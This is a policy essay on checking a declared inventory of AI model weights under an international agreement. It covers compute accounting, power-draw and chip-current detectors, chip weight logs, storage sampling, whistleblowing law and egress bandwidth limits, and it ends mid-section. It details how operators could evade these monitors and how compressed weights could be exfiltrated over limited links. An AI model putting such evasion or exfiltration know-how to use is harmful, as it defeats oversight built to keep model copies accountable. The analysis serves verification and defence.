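Copying a model leaves little trace, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors who knew how much computation a party's chips had done could estimate which models that computation should have produced, then compare the estimate with the declaration. This method, called compute accounting, is the main alternative to counting files.

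### Why chips are easier to count than weights

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues compare the resources that go into large-scale AI by how specialised they are and how large a physical footprint they have. Inspectors can monitor a specialised resource without examining much unrelated activity, and a resource with a large footprint is hard to hide.

| Resource | Specialised for large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
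|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only chips do well on both specificity to AI and ease of detection. Electricity comes close, because AI data centres use an unusual amount of power for their size. But power has many other uses, and a developer can spread its chips over several sites. The table has no row for weights, which would rank alongside algorithms. A weights file has hardly any use outside AI, so an inspector who found one would recognise it, but it is easy to hide because it fits on a portable drive.

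Baker and colleagues limit their argument to "large-scale" activity, meaning the work that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Checking smaller-scale activity would require more precise methods and intrude more on ordinary computing.

### Known and unknown data centres

A party could make an undeclared model on chips that inspectors know about or on chips that they don't. For known chips, inspectors have to check that the declared work accounts for the chips' time. They also have to look for unknown chips, which may be in a separate building or in an undeclared part of a known data centre.

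A party that wanted to cheat would try to evade the weaker check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing a hidden run in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, their chance of catching the party would be about 30%. The party could also split its work between known and hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check, so that two amounts too small to notice cannot add up to a violation.

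Scher and Thiergart would find unknown chips by tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and searches could miss many small sites training a model together over a network.

Electricity records could provide a second check, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, draw about 26 kilowatts including cooling, as much as 20 American households use. A cluster used for training draws that power day and night. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but few have such a steady load. In a sample of buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had one.

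Chips that share a larger business's electricity meter would not stand out in this way, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as US workplace safety inspectors make each year, roughly 30,000. Larger projects could be hidden at fewer sites. A run of 10²⁷ operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about 50 American industrial sites use enough power to hide that demand. These estimates leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid.

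### From chips to an expected list of models

Suppose the example developer trained its base model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and each of its 40 branches with 4 × 10²⁴, all in one data centre with 100,000 H100s. Inspectors could work out what its declaration should contain in four steps:

1. They confirm the number and type of chips against the chip register. An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour.
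2. They measure how long the chips were busy, for instance with electricity meters on the servers, protected by seals and cameras. In this example, the meters show that all the chips were busy for 120 days, which is 288 million chip-hours.
3. They calculate how many chip-hours the declared runs should have taken. This is the number of declared operations divided by the chip's peak operations per hour, multiplied by utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieved. At 40% utilisation, the base run accounts for 140 million chip-hours and the branches for 112 million.
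4. They list the weights that each run must have produced. The base run and its branches should have left 41 finished models, along with checkpoints. Each of these should appear in the declaration or the site record, unless the developer has a record of deleting it.

The declared runs leave about 35 million chip-hours unexplained. The developer may have used them for failed runs, small experiments or serving customers, and it would have to produce records of this work. If it could not, the inspectors would have grounds to suspect missing models, but they would not know how many, because the same chip-hours could have produced another 12 branches, a single model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or no model worth keeping.

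The calculation can also reveal an undeclared data centre. If the declared runs needed 350 million chip-hours and the declared chips were busy for only 288 million, some of the training probably took place elsewhere.

Inspectors must also confirm that the declared runs took place, for instance by replaying parts of them on a trusted cluster. Otherwise, a developer could invent a run to account for computing time it used on a hidden one.

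### How accurate the accounts would have to be

A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% utilisation performs about 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors can explain all but 2% of this work, about 2 × 10²⁴ operations remain, which is twice the ceiling for training a new model in the draft by Scher and colleagues and 20 times its ceiling for post-training. Inspectors would have to explain 99% of the work to rule out a hidden run at the training ceiling, and 99.9% to rule out one at the post-training ceiling. The unexplained amount also builds up over time, like the inventory difference at a nuclear plant, and at 2% it would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations after a year.

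Utilisation is a large source of error. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the software, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. Suppose the developer declares a run of 10²⁶ operations on this cluster, whose chips were busy for 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 40% utilisation, they will calculate that the run took 70 million chip-hours, nearly the whole total. But if utilisation was actually 50%, the run took only 56 million. The other 16 million would have been enough for 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 28 times the training ceiling.

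If inspectors assumed 50% to be safe, an honest developer that achieved only 40% would appear to have 16 million chip-hours missing. Baker and colleagues would use a high but achievable estimate and offer developers technical help to reach it, perhaps with financial compensation. They also suggest comparing the chips' pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce, which would make the result depend less on one assumed percentage.

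Another option is to prevent unexplained chip hours in different parts of a data centre from being combined into one large run. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group, but external connections too slow for efficient training across groups. At 40% utilisation, an unexplained 2% of one group's chip hours amounts to about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations a month. At that rate, reaching the post-training ceiling would take more than three years. This arrangement suits chips that serve customers, but not a large declared training run, which needs fast connections throughout the cluster.

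### What power and network measurements can show

Wasil, Reed and colleagues warned in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that estimates based on a data centre's total energy use might reveal only large violations. More recent measurements support the warning. Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) how much hidden work an energy reading would fail to rule out on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip.

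The difficulty is that the energy needed for an operation varies. Even when inspectors know the number format of the declared work, each operation may take between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). A hidden operation in a simpler format may take only 0.51. Inspectors have to allow for the most expensive honest run, so a developer whose declared work is cheap has energy to spare. If the declared work fills 42% of the chip's capacity, the spare energy would pay for hidden work equal to

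0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 ≈ 0.90

of the chip's full capacity. Uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because the chip performs operations in the simpler format twice as fast.

Real schedules may never reach this worst case, but in an experiment the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without raising its total energy use. Adding every check and assumption they considered brought the worst case down to 0.059. One of those checks requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, which they currently have no reliable way to determine. The researchers measured individual chips, and it is not yet known how to extend the result to a whole data centre. If 0.059 did apply to the 100,000-chip cluster, its operator could hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, 15 times the training ceiling.

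Power readings are better at showing what kind of work chips are doing. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations with two power readings a second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise in the study let 13% of runs escape detection for a day, but in a small-scale test it nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

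This detector would be most useful in a data centre that had declared only inference, and less useful where inspectors already expected to see training. The smallest hidden run in the simulations used a fifth of the power that went to AI work, ten times the unexplained 2% in the example. Other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector, and the researchers have not yet tested it on a real data centre.

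Sensors closer to the chip are more accurate. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours. A program that had learned only from recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals in which the chip was training a model, including when the training was disguised in any of five ways. However, if the operator secretly trains a model while the reference recordings are being made, the program can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording.

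Readings from the chips' own software are easier to collect, but the operator controls them. Kimpson and colleagues report that Rahman and Tajdari identified training from such readings with 98.2% accuracy, but that accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when disguised.

Network monitoring is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre with 100,000 or more AI chips, without letting inspectors extract the owner's secrets. The device would not capture the traffic between chips inside the building, where most of the evidence of training is. Additional taps could do so, but Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of their data as unsolved research problems.

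### Chips that keep a record of the weights

Power and network readings are only indirect evidence of which models a chip has held. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed having each chip's firmware, its built-in control software, occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show how it had produced those weights. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their logs and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a declared run. A snapshot that matched no declared run would be evidence of an undeclared model.

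With these logs, inspectors would not need to know how efficiently the chips had worked. Suppose a hidden run used 2% of a data centre's chips, and each of those chips logged at least one snapshot of it. Inspectors who read the logs of 149 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of finding the run, whether the data centre had 10,000 chips or 100,000.

Matching a snapshot to the inventory is easiest when the chip was running a finished model, because inference does not change the weights. Inspectors would only have to allow for how the developer had divided the model among its chips. A snapshot from training will usually fall between two saved checkpoints. In the example base run, it would come an average of 250 steps after the previous save. Repeating those steps would take 5 × 10²³ operations, or about a week on 800 H100s at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, so inspectors could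 do this for only a few snapshots.

The necessary firmware does not exist yet. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on the chip was one to five years away. In November 2026, Kimpson and colleagues wrote that there was still no monitoring firmware available whose integrity outsiders could confirm. Scher and Thiergart also described a separate secure processor that could save snapshots of a chip's memory. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

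Researchers have made more progress on the developer's side of the proposal. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud) studies ways for a developer to prove which data produced a set of weights. Such a proof could also show how much computation the training took. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick tests of a model's behaviour during training with occasional replay. Liu and Sharma tested this method on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, so the example model is 500 times larger than their largest.

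*SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to store fewer checkpoints. The developer commits to the hashes of its checkpoints after each pass through the training data, and a random draw then selects the segments it must keep for inspection. It can delete the others. Under an agreement that used this method, inspectors would often find a hash with no matching file, and the rules would have to treat that as normal.

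These methods can show that a declared run is genuine but cannot reveal a secret one, so the chip logs are the more valuable half of Shavit's proposal for checking an inventory.

### Models and copies that the accounts would miss

Compute accounting is best at finding unlisted base runs and large branches. It cannot find an extra copy of a listed model, because copying a file uses almost no chip time. Shavit acknowledges this limit and leaves small training runs out of scope.

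Small changes to a model are also hard to detect. A branch that took 10²³ operations would use 0.1% of the cluster's monthly computation, and a party could train it on chips outside any monitored facility. Most adapters would take even less, and rounding a model's weights or merging models takes hardly any. Inspectors would have to look for these models in other ways, such as through reports from staff.

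The other large gap concerns models made before monitoring began. The first declaration consists entirely of such models, and nobody will have meter readings or chip logs from when they were trained. The best substitute is probably billing records, since cloud companies already charge by the chip-hour. These could at least set an upper limit. A company that had used 100,000 H100s for two years at 40% utilisation could have performed about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for 12 base runs like the example. If most of the chips were serving customers, the amount used for training would be much lower, and inspectors would need the booking records to work out how much lower. They could be more confident in the accounts for models trained after the agreement began.

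### Whether an idle copy matters

Supporters of compute accounting can reply that a hidden copy is harmless while it sits on a drive, because a party would need monitored chips to run the full example model.

Monitoring makes a hidden copy useless only if inspectors know which weights those chips are running, which power meters cannot show. Without chip logs, a party could run an unlisted model and claim the chips were serving customers. If the chips kept logs, the model would leave a snapshot that matched no entry on the list. An extra copy of a listed model would still match, but the party would have to explain the chip time the copy used.

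Baker and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, in which the developer encrypts every copy of its weights so that only monitored chips can decrypt them. A stolen or forgotten copy would then be unusable on other chips. This would not protect against unencrypted copies made before the safeguard was in place.

The reply also assumes that the model is too large for unmonitored chips, which is true of the full example model but not of its 4-bit version. Parshall notes that the draft also limits the memory of unregistered clusters to 1,280 gigabytes, but that is more than twice what the 4-bit version needs.

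A cluster of this size could do a lot of work. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per weight, or 2 trillion for the example model if it uses all its weights for each token. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s could generate up to 5 billion tokens a week. Chips usually generate text much less efficiently, but even a tenth of that rate would give 500 million tokens a week. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not have to run on a large scale to be dangerous.

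The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is also likely to keep falling. Parshall uses a projection in which algorithms become 50% more efficient each year, even under an agreement that restricts research. At that rate, after five years developers could train an equally capable model with less than a seventh of the computation. A model that takes less computation to train is often smaller, so it can run on fewer chips. The holder of an old model could also compress its weights further as methods improve, or distil it into a smaller model.

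A limit based on computing power, like the one in the draft, accounts for faster chips. For example, a single Nvidia server with eight B200 chips would exceed the limit because it is equivalent to about 18 H100s. But the limit does not account for models that need less computing power, so the parties would have to lower it over time. Each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses and universities under inspection.

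Even a copy too large to run in secret could be valuable to a party planning to leave the agreement. Retraining the example base model would take about two months on 100,000 H100s, during which other countries might notice and respond. A party that had kept a copy could start using it as soon as it controlled enough chips.

Inspectors should judge how much a hidden copy of a model matters by the smallest cluster that could run it, and revise that figure as compression improves. If a model needs hundreds of chips, they can rely mainly on monitoring the chips, as long as no party seems likely to withdraw from the agreement. They have to search for hidden copies of capable models that can run on clusters too small to be monitored.

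## Looking for undeclared copies: storage, staff and intelligence

Chip monitoring would not expose a hidden copy that runs on a few chips, as the 4-bit version of the example model can. Inspectors would have to find the file itself or hear about it from someone who knew.

### What a search of storage can find

A large AI company might store an exabyte of data, which is a million terabytes. The full 2-terabyte model would fill two millionths of that, and reading the whole store over one 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 25 years.

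Inspectors could sample the store instead. If they read 1.5 million random one-megabyte blocks (1.5 terabytes in total), they would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one block of the model. Unencrypted 16-bit weights are fairly easy to recognise because most of them are close to zero. For each block of weights, the inspectors would ask which file it came from and look for that file on the list. About 25,000 of the blocks would come from the example developer's declared saves, so software would have to do the matching.

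Sampling works much less well on encrypted data, which looks like random numbers to anyone without the key. A careful company encrypts nearly everything it stores, so inspectors would have to ask it to decrypt each block they picked. If it could not decrypt 1% of them, the unreadable part of the store would be about 10,000 terabytes, enough for 5,000 copies of the model. The company may have an innocent reason for lacking a key, since some companies destroy keys to erase old data quickly. An agreement could therefore require holders to decrypt or delete any data they control. For data that a cloud company's customers have encrypted, this requirement would have to apply to the customers.

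Inspectors can use records to look for undeclared copies without opening any files. A storage catalogue lists each file's size, owner and creation date, so inspectors could pick out every collection of files large enough to be a listed model and ask what it is. Access logs show who read a file and where the data went. Copying a model means reading all of it, but so does loading it onto chips, which a busy service may do many times a day. Inspectors could therefore ask about complete reads that did not end at a registered chip cluster. If the company had to send inspectors a hash of each day's log, it could not rewrite the log later undetected, though it could still falsify an entry before sending the hash.

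Backup contracts can show where to look for forgotten copies. If a supplier keeps tapes for seven years, a model that the company deleted last year should still be on one of them, and the supplier's invoices may show where that tape is stored. The cloud company's separate return may point to more accounts to search. None of these records would cover copies on portable drives.

### How many people would know

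*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the study by Baker and colleagues, lists who might know about each kind of violation. If a party lied about a declared model, the officials who ordered the lie and anyone who helped deceive the monitoring equipment would know, and the researchers and engineers who worked on the model might notice. If the party secretly trained a model in a known data centre, the staff who manage the chips might know too. If it used a secret data centre, the people who might know would also include builders, guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and finance, procurement and legal staff.

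These groups can be large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people publicly listed as contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who could report some violations, such as data-centre maintenance staff.

Their breakdown has no category for a stored copy. The group involved in hiding one would be very small, perhaps the person who ordered the copy, the person who made it and whoever keeps the key.

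If each of n people who know a secret has a probability p of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 87% when 200 people know and 5% when five do. A hidden training run is more like the 200-person case, and a hidden copy is more like the five-person case. Each of the five would need a 13% chance of reporting the copy for inspectors to have an even chance of hearing about it.

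Assuming that people decide independently whether to report inflates the larger figure. Colleagues share the same managers, loyalties and fears, so they may all stay silent for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the workplace is so intimidating that nobody would report anything, and otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of exposure with 200 people drops from 87% to 49%. With five people, it hardly changes.

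The longer an undeclared copy is kept, the more likely it is to be exposed. If the 1% applies to each year and the same five people keep the secret for ten years, the chance of exposure rises to about 40%. Over the years, people also fall out with their employers, retire or move abroad.

The number of people who could expose a violation also depends on whether the employer left a whole model off the list or only an extra copy. Hundreds of engineers may remember working on a model without knowing that their employer failed to declare it, and any of them could notice the omission if inspectors showed them the list. The employer might reply that it had deleted the model, but it would then have to produce a record of the deletion. If the employer declared the model but hid an extra copy, the entry would look right to everyone except the few who know about the additional site.

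Baker and colleagues warn that automation could leave fewer people working on AI, and so fewer who could report a violation. They suggest that developers might have to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

### Interviews in which staff check the list

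An employee who suspects a violation may be unable to contact inspectors safely. Encrypted messaging doesn't help someone whose employer has tampered with their computer or is filming their desk. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that companies regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit wouldn't give a whistleblower away.

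At the office, employees would check the declarations that relate to their own work. The company would load these onto a computer, and one representative from each side would supervise from where neither could see the screen. This way, the inspectors would not learn the company's secrets, and the company would not see what the employee was looking at. The inspectors would take only a hash, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declaration that the company filed. This would fit a sealed inventory well, because an engineer could check a model's entry before the company had revealed it to any inspector.

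Companies with 100,000 employees could not send them all to meet inspectors. They would send those who work most closely with the models, and could be tempted to leave out people who knew things the company wanted to hide. Inspectors could compare the visitors' names with the author lists of published papers and test whether each visitor had the knowledge their job required. For a weights inventory, the visitors should include storage administrators and backup staff as well as researchers, because storage and backup staff are more likely to have seen an unexplained copy.

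Interviews can also expose a violation that nobody intends to report. If a company has told its staff to lie, their accounts may contradict each other on details such as dates or the name of a training run. Baker and colleagues say that better lie-detection technology could make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. The two sides would agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, and employees would not be allowed to hand over models, data or code. A group of five loyal employees with a simple story could probably get through such an interview without being caught.

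### Rewards

Reporting can be expensive for the whistleblower. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Rewards can offset such losses. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 the investment firm Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and according to Wasil and colleagues, three whistleblowers received $83 million.

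An AI agreement could not simply pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, because a state that broke the agreement might never pay one. The parties would have to set up a fund in advance and pay fixed rewards, perhaps larger ones for reporting a model near the frontier. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after inspectors have independently confirmed the allegation. They also mention asylum, which may matter more than money to an engineer whose own government ordered a copy left out of the declaration.

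### Whether current laws would protect the whistleblower

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The best-known proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which six senators from both parties introduced. It would bar employers from punishing current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI violation". That term covers breaches of federal law and failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Sayidali and colleagues report that two of the senators proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. They still described both texts as proposals in August.

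The bill would protect reports to American regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress and managers at the company, but it does not mention international bodies. Its definition also refers to the "development, deployment, or use" of AI, and a court might not regard storing an idle model as any of these. A false inventory would clearly qualify only if Congress had made filing one a federal offence, and even then an employee would be safer telling an American agency than the inspectors.

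California's SB 53 has similar limits. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, and any employee can report a breach to the authorities. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, says this is the first time employees have had legal protection for correcting such statements. A false inventory might count as a misleading statement about risk management, but this is far from certain. Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 mentions storage in its definition of catastrophic risk, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Contractors have no protection, and the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, protects safety staff who report to California's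 Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, so it too does not cover reports to an international inspectorate.

The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects more people, including suppliers, job applicants and former staff, and makes the employer prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report. According to Koivula and Koch's guide to the directive, it explicitly covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The European Commission began enforcing the act that day, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office has a reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office should normally report back within three months.

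A false declaration to an international body would fall under the directive only if it also breached EU law in a field that the directive covers. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection extends to risks from models that a company uses only internally, and the case for covering a model in storage is weaker still. The directive also excludes some national security matters, so it may not protect someone who reports a hidden military model. Its most useful provision lets whistleblowers go public if they have reason to suspect that the authorities are colluding with the wrongdoer. AIWI and CARMA's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes that the American bill protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

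The main problem for a weights agreement is that a government may have colluded in falsifying the list. In that case, a law that protects only reports to the government's own agencies would require whistleblowers to report to the government that took part. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues already protects people who report falsified declarations. Each party would also need to make false filing an offence under its own law, name the inspectorate as a permitted recipient of reports, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and the staff of cloud companies.

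### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden models without the other side's consent by recruiting insiders, intercepting messages and breaking into computer networks. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to states, which have decades of experience, because an international agency with its own spies would be a new threat to every member. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A smaller country could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, since each has a strong interest in catching the other.

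Intelligence agencies are better suited to finding data centres than files. Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring large payments and customs records for purchases of AI hardware, but storing a copy of the weights takes only a cheap drive. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that one state cannot reliably learn in detail what computations another is carrying out, and that unilateral methods are therefore likely to contribute little in this area. A stored copy involves no computation, so agencies would depend on an informant or an intercepted message to find it.

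Breaking into a company's network to look for undeclared weights also looks the same as trying to steal them. A government that caught a rival breaking in would have no reason to accept verification as an excuse. The parties could agree not to obstruct satellites, but they are unlikely to accept intrusions into the systems that hold their most valuable models.

### A challenge inspection for files

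A tip from an employee or an intelligence agency is useful only if inspectors can act on it. States have apparently never used the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a weights agreement should specify events that lead to an inspection without an accusation. For example, a cloud company might report an account that the developer had not listed, a chip's log might contain weights that match no entry in the inventory, or two employees might separately describe an undeclared model.

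Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous evidence. Inspectors would usually start by requesting clarification. They would then investigate particular buildings, staff or activities, taking samples more often and conducting more interviews than would be practical everywhere. After that, they could use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows.

The most urgent step for files is to preserve the evidence. As soon as inspectors gave notice, the holder and its cloud company would have to freeze the named accounts, suspend automatic deletion and keep all access and network logs. An independent cloud company could take a read-only snapshot of an account without waiting for the customer, even if it could not decrypt the contents. Inspectors would still have to reach the offices and backup stores before anyone carried a drive away.

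An inspection should cover named accounts, rooms and backup sets rather than everything a company owns. Inspectors could examine the catalogue and logs for these, have the holder decrypt a random sample of blocks, seal any loose drives and interview the people with access. If they found an unlisted file, they could test it on a trusted cluster to see whether it was a working model and whether it was derived from a listed one.

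To protect secrets, both sides would approve a search program in advance. The program would run on the holder's premises and report only whether it had found weights that matched no entry in the inventory. Baker and colleagues note that a test with a yes-or-no result reveals the least, and that even a few kilobytes of output could leak an algorithm or some training data. If the result was unclear, the company's employees could examine the disputed files for the inspectors, who would look at the files only as a last resort. A cloud company's other customers would need similar protection, since their data may be stored on the same machines.

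In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that a party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop the party from running a hidden model on those chips, but the copy would still exist, and the shutdown could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, so that a party could not commit several that add up to a serious one.

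Inspectors learn only a little if they find nothing. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a party has hidden a copy in a certain place, and that their search has a 30% chance of finding a copy if it is there. If they find nothing, the probability that the copy is there falls only to about 15%.

### Whether such a declaration is worth having

Supporters of an inventory can argue that it is useful even if inspectors can't confirm that it is complete. Any undeclared copy found later would be proof of a breach, and whistleblowers would have a definite claim to contradict. Compiling the list also makes honest companies look for models they have forgotten.

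Critics can reply that the list rewards liars. An honest party declares its best models and accepts limits on them, while a dishonest one declares only its second-best models and keeps the best hidden. Inspectors would then confirm that everything on both lists was genuine, and politicians might take this to mean that nothing was hidden. Suspicion can be as harmful as false confidence, because a party that has declared everything, like Iraq, cannot prove it.

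The supporters' argument depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of discovery. Cankaya's rule is that the average loss from cheating must exceed the average gain. Under that rule, a party with an 87% chance of exposure would be deterred by a penalty slightly larger than its gain, but with a 5% chance the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain. Great powers could impose few penalties that large on one another, so the threat of proof will deter hidden training much better than hidden copying.

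The critics' objection is strongest if the parties give something up because they believe the list is complete, for instance by monitoring chips less. It is much weaker if the agreement would still be safe with a hidden copy on each side. A declaration is then worth having if the parties can seal the sensitive entries and inspectors report "no undeclared models found" rather than "no undeclared models". But if a single hidden copy could cause a catastrophe or give its owner a decisive advantage, a declaration would not make the agreement safe, and the parties would have had to prevent anyone from training that model.

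## After the first declaration: new copies, deletions and corrections

Nobody can undo a copy made before the baseline date, and a company that kept no logs at the time may be unable to show whether anyone made one. Later copies are easier to control because, once the agreement applies, the parties can decide where weights are stored, who holds the keys, how much data can leave each building and which events are logged. Anyone making a new hidden copy has to get past those controls, but one made earlier can stay where it is.

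How much this helps depends on the agreement. If development continues within limits, models trained under the controls will eventually overtake the older ones, and a hidden old copy will lose much of its value. Under a complete halt, the models that existed at the start remain the most capable, so copies made before the controls began matter for as long as the halt lasts.

### Counting devices instead of files

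If only monitored chips can decrypt a model, the parties can ignore how many encrypted copies exist and control the devices that handle the key:

1. The manufacturer gives each AI chip a secret identity key that never leaves the chip.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with another key, created inside a tamper-resistant module.
3. The module releases this key only to chips on an agreed list, after two people approve, and logs each release.
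4. The chip decrypts the weights internally and runs only approved software.

Inspectors would then count modules and chips, which have serial numbers and take up space. If the example developer had 10,000 H100s on the list, it could run at most 400 copies of the full model at once, however many encrypted files it stored.

The scheme fails if anyone has ever held the key, or the unencrypted weights, outside the protected hardware. A typical key is only 32 bytes long. The count is complete only if the model has been inside the system since its first training step. For older models, the count covers only copies made since the developer encrypted the weights.

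Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of an eight-chip Nvidia B200 server with and without this kind of encryption. With encryption, running models was about 1–3% slower and training was 10–13% slower, although badly configured software could lose 30–40% of its speed. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection is secure.

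Security against the owner of the machines is the harder problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It calls for chips that store keys where the host computer cannot reach them and that may wipe sensitive data if someone tampers with them. Current chips fall short of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial designs do not try to resist physical attacks. The draft's goal is to make the top level achievable by 2028 or 2029.

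Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts which security work matters most (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026). Protecting models while they run came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Engineers have yet to design and build such a module.

These designs protect a company from thieves, but inspectors must also consider that the company itself may want an extra copy. If the company alone decided which software to approve, it could approve a program that exports the weights. Under an agreement, inspectors would have to vet that software and give one of the two approvals for each release of a key.

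### Limiting the data that leaves a building

A second control takes advantage of the large size of the weights by limiting how much data can leave a data centre. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. The limit therefore works even against methods of theft that its designers did not foresee.

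The limit has to suit the smallest useful version of the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights 16-fold with little loss of ability. If the same were possible for the example model, the times to send it would be:

| Version of the example model | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
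| Full, 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| 4-bit, 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Compressed 16-fold, 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days |

Companies have begun to use such limits. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights and can block unusual traffic. It expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to remove a model before being noticed. The work also required the company to find out how data was leaving its systems, which is information an inspector would want.

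The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further and would put systems that hold the most sensitive weights in isolated "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, with hardware that caps outgoing data. No network would connect one enclave to another. RAND says that data centres for running models can be built to this standard today, with one-way data links, using proven technology.

A tight cap on outgoing data suits a model that only researchers use, but not a popular public service. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 1.6 gigabytes of plain text every second, at four bytes per token. A channel with that capacity could carry the full example model in 21 minutes. For public services, inspectors would need to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume.

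### Checking a model's answers for hidden data

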